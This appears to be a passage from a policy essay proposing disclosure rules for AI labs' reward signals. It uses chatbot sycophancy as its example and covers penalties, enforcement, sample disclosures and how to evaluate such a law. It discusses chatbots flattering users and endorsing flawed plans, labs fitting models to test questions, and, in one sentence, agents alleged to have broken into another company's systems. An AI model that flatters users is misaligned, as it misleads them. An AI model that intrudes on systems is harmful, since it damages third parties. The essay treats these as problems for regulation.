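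Labs will train their models to do well on any test that the law makes important. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends that companies using test scores to show compliance disclose how hard the questions are, who wrote the hardest ones, when the test last changed, and whether anyone has checked the training data for the questions. The questions can stay private. These disclosures would help outsiders notice when companies choose favorable tests, but would not stop companies from choosing them.

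The test must also penalize a chatbot for rejecting sound business plans. Otherwise, a chatbot could score well by criticizing every plan, just as a surgeon can lower their patients' death rate by refusing the sickest. Half the plans in the test should be sound, and the lab should report how often the chatbot wrongly rejects them.

### One format, two versions

Shen and colleagues recommend a common disclosure form and a single website for all the filings. They note that critics called California's privacy disclosures "functionally useless" after the state let companies write them without a standard format. The European Commission already provides a template for summaries of training data.

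The form should also require companies to explain how their models handle conflicts between rules. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, Chan notes that OpenAI's Model Spec has more than 30 principles. Even 30 principles make 435 pairs, so a company can't explain every conflict. Chan interprets the code as requiring companies to explain only the conflicts that could significantly affect the risks the code covers. By the same logic, a form about flattery would require companies to explain what their models do when kindness and candor conflict.

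Disclosures that can be compared across companies can weaken competition as well as strengthen it. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which mandatory price disclosure weakened competition among gasoline stations by making it easier for them to coordinate. If labs could see that approval made up about 15% of every rival's optimization target, they might feel little pressure to lower their own share. Published flattery rates are less likely to have this effect, since a lab can win customers by having the lowest rate.

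The public version should fit on one page. Regulators and auditors would also get the exact weights, training settings, test questions and records of launch decisions. Europe already varies the detail by reader. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), signatories of the EU code must give the AI Office model documentation on request, and must give companies that build on their models up-to-date information within 14 days. The public may get only a summary or nothing.

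Companies could move everything interesting into the confidential version. An auditor could reduce this risk by stating publicly whether the short public version is a fair summary and what the company did not let the auditor see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments of AI do not use nonpublic information as extensively as is normal in more established industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. If the public version gave the level, readers could tell a quick review from a thorough one, including when the reviewers are embedded assessors.

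### Incentives that a lab can give up

In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, disclosure worked best when advisers could avoid the conflict of interest. An AI rule could therefore ask yes-or-no questions about incentives that a lab can remove, such as whether training rewards users' approval, longer conversations, or purchases from advertisers. A lab that wanted to answer "no" could change its training.

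General warnings are less useful, partly because people stop noticing them. Guha and colleagues give the example of California's cancer warnings, which are so common that people often ignore them.

But a lab might be able to answer "no" without changing what it optimizes for, by deleting its thumbs-up data but keeping a reward model that had already learned from those clicks. So the question would have to cover every signal derived from users' approval, and an auditor would have to trace where the reward models came from.

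A "no" isn't always better for users, because a lab might discard useful feedback to get a cleaner report. A lab that answers "yes" could defend itself by using its measured flattery rate to show that training on approval data hasn't made its model flatter people.

### Notice on the day of the change

Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that under SB 53 a company can drop a safety commitment by publishing an updated policy. A notice requirement would make the change easy to see, though it would not prevent it. The lab would have to publish the old and new wording side by side, with the date and a reason. Signatories to the EU code already have to keep earlier versions of their documentation for ten years.

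Requiring notice could slow useful updates. Guha and colleagues warn that developers may take longer to fix problems if each release needs a lot of paperwork. The rule could avoid most of the delay by requiring notice on the day of release instead of approval beforehand. It could also limit notice to significant changes, such as a new reward signal, a signal that moves into a different band, or a flattery rate that rises by more than two percentage points.

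Some American lawmakers want even more frequent reports. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes a proposed federal law, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, under which developers would publish monthly updates on the data their models use in operation. For optimization targets, monthly reports could be worse than notice of each change, since they might arrive weeks after a harmful update and would often contain nothing new.

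### What a violation should cost

Shen and colleagues say that a disclosure law should make one agency mainly responsible for enforcement, fund it adequately, and set penalties in proportion to the violation. Funding matters because few AI experts work in government. Guha and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into public service in 2022.

To deter vagueness, the expected penalty has to be greater than what the company gains from it:

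q × F > G

Here q is the chance that the enforcer catches and penalizes the company, F is the fine and G is the gain. Suppose an honest disclosure would cost a company $5 million a year in lost subscriptions, and a vague one has a one-in-ten chance of bringing a penalty. The fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter vagueness. With a fine of $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53, the expected penalty would be only $100,000. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, the maximum rate for model developers under the EU AI Act, would be $150 million for a company with $5 billion in turnover. The expected penalty would be $15 million, enough to deter the company.

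These invented figures assume a single violation, and the total could be much larger if a court counted each day or each user separately. Funding and fines can partly replace each other. In this example, if a better-funded agency raised the chance of a penalty to one in two, a fine of just over $10 million would be enough.

Heavy penalties could lead lawyers to make every sentence of a disclosure vaguer. But Shen and colleagues point out that a developer may prefer to break AB 2013 and risk a small penalty rather than disclose something that could bring a much larger copyright or privacy suit. An AI rule would therefore have to penalize an empty or vague entry at least as heavily as an honest mistake, and reduce the penalty for companies that promptly correct their own errors.

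The enforcer also needs standards it can apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that labs' safety frameworks often use discretionary language, which limits what a regulator can verify. For example, it is nearly impossible for a lab to break a promise to "test for flattery where appropriate."

Outsiders couldn't see most violations, so an enforcer would depend on audits and tips from employees. Americans for Responsible Innovation says SB 53 has no systematic way to verify that companies comply, and expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects. A rule on optimization targets should protect any employee or contractor who can see the reward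 settings, including those who don't work on safety.

### A weak and a strong disclosure

The table shows two versions of a one-page disclosure for Harbor, an imaginary chatbot. All the details are invented.

| Item | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Harbor | Harbor consumer chatbot, version 4.2, released March 3, 2027 |
| Behavioral target | Harbor is helpful, honest and respectful. | Harbor points out serious flaws in a user's plan. When kindness and candor conflict, it softens the wording but keeps the criticism. |
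| Reward signals | We use many signals, including user feedback. | Accuracy 40–60%, expert ratings 20–30%, users' approval 10–20%, safety 5–15% |
| How we chose this version | We consider many aspects of quality. | We compared four candidates on accuracy and on how many users returned within a week. This one came second on accuracy and first on returns. |
| Measured behavior | We test Harbor extensively. | Endorsed 14% of 1,000 seriously flawed plans and rejected 5% of 1,000 sound ones. The previous version endorsed 11% and rejected 5%. |
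| Incentives we could remove | We may benefit when you use Harbor. | Users' approval: yes. Length of conversation: no. Advertisers' sales: no. |
| Latest change | We are always improving Harbor. | On March 3, the share for users' approval rose from under 10% to 10–20%. |
| Outside check | Our experts review our practices. | An auditor confirmed the reward shares and measured 15% on private test questions. |

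Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to help its small-business customers. The bank would learn nothing from the weak version that distinguishes Harbor from its rivals. With the strong version, it could compare the 14% with other chatbots' rates and ask why it rose from 11%. It could also ask for the previous version of the chatbot, or for a contract that lets it leave if the rate goes above 15%. The page doesn't prove that the larger approval share caused the increase, but the bank would know to ask whether it did.

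A regulator would struggle to prove any line of the weak version false. For example, "We use many signals" stays true whatever the weights are. With the strong version, the regulator can compare the approval band with the training settings and repeat the flattery test. If approval's true share were 35%, the company would have made a false statement about a number, which is much easier to prove than a broken promise to be honest.

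A rival can copy the weak version word for word because it fits almost any chatbot. The strong version lets a rival advertise a lower flattery rate. It also reveals roughly how Harbor's maker balances its signals and suggests that giving approval more weight may bring users back. This puts the company at a real disadvantage and could encourage the rival to reward approval too. The rival still wouldn't have the prompts, expert ratings, exact weights or starting model it would need to copy Harbor.

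### When a duty or a ban would be better

Disclosure is most useful when people reasonably want different things and can choose between products. Some users want blunt criticism and others want encouragement, so it makes sense to let them compare chatbots rather than have lawmakers decide how much warmth is too much.

Disclosure is a poor remedy for harm to people who never chose the product. Hugging Face was not deciding whether to use OpenAI's agents when they broke into its systems, and a better model spec would not have protected it. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office's announcement of its lawsuit, says the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. The state's allegations are unproven, but the principle is a good reason to impose duties on a developer instead of relying on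 its customers' choices.

A ban is also better than disclosure when almost everyone agrees on the answer. Parents should not have to compare how often different chatbots have romantic conversations with children. A law can prohibit these conversations, require companies to test for them, and penalize companies that ignore the results. For less extreme problems, a law can impose a duty that leaves the company some freedom, such as requiring a flattery test before every major release without setting a maximum score.

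Disclosure alone is especially weak against catastrophic risks, because the action cycle depends on people learning from harm and responding to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk even after finding one in a model already in use. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, said it "does a little, not enough". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for a defined procedure to restrict, pause or prohibit the use of a model in the most serious cases.

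The main argument against duties and bans is that governments may not yet know what to require. Guha and colleagues note that disclosure needs less agreement and expertise than either. Lawmakers who disagree about whether police should use facial recognition might still agree that police should say when they use it. Guha and colleagues also warn that disclosure can become a politically easy substitute for action, for example when governments require reports on environmental harm instead of taxing carbon or investing in cleaner power.

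Disclosure and a legal duty can work in sequence, as they did with trans fat, which had to be labeled before it was almost entirely banned. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends collecting reports of harm from AI systems in use, which could show regulators where their existing powers are enough and where they need new ones. A disclosure rule could similarly specify when a duty would follow. For example, the agency could set a limit on flattery if labs still reported high rates of it after two years of disclosure.

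### How to test whether the rule worked

In this invented example, a law requires some labs to publish how often their models flatter users. An independent tester measures flattery in models from labs the law covers and labs it doesn't, both before and after the law takes effect.

| | Sycophantic answers before | Sycophantic answers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered labs | 20% | 12% | −8 points |
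| Other labs | 20% | 17% | −3 points |
| Estimated effect of the rule | | | −5 points |

Flattery fell by 8 points at the covered labs, but it also fell by 3 points at the other labs, perhaps because of better training methods or bad press. If the covered labs would have improved by the same 3 points without the rule, the rule accounts for the remaining 5. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

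Labs could make the rule's effect look too large by training their models on questions like the tester's. Suppose the covered labs did this, and flattery in real conversations fell only from 20% to 16%. If the other labs' test results matched their real conversations, the true effect would be 1 point. The tester would need private questions that change regularly and, ideally, a sample of real conversations with identifying details removed.

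Copying would have the opposite effect. Uncovered labs might reduce flattery because their covered rivals had started advertising low rates. If this caused 2 of their 3 points of improvement, only 1 point would have happened without the rule, and the rule's true effect on the covered labs would be 7 points.

Testing should also begin before the legislature votes, to catch any changes labs make before the law takes effect. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues reasoned that developers on Hugging Face would react to the EU AI Act's transparency duties once those duties took effect. Large labs with many lawyers might act earlier, as some food companies may have done before trans fat labels became mandatory. If covered labs had already cut flattery from 24% to 20% in preparation for the law, a comparison that started on the day it took effect would miss those 4 percentage points.

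Chance could also produce some or all of the measured effect. If the tester used 1,000 answers for each of the four percentages in the table, the 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from about 0.3 to 9.7 points. With 10,000 answers each, it would run from about 3.5 to 6.5. Both intervals are too narrow because answers from the same lab are not independent, and a single lab's decision can change thousands of them. With six labs, there are 20 ways to choose which three are covered. If the rule did nothing and every choice were equally likely, the three covered labs would still be the three that improved most one time in 20.

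There may also be few labs that the rule doesn't cover, since a national rule would apply to every major lab that sells in the United States. Smaller labs would be exempt, but they have different customers and budgets, so they might not have followed the same trend as the major labs without the rule.

An agency could get a fairer comparison by introducing the rule in stages. In the first year, a randomly chosen half of the labs would publish their flattery rates, and the other half would publish how often their models sound certain about wrong answers. The independent tester would measure both behaviors at every lab, so each group would serve as the comparison for the other. In the second year, every lab would publish both rates. The groups would still be small, and a lab might work on both problems from the start because it knew it would have to publish both rates eventually. But a one-year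 delay would do users little harm, and the agency would learn whether publishing a rate had changed the behavior it measured.
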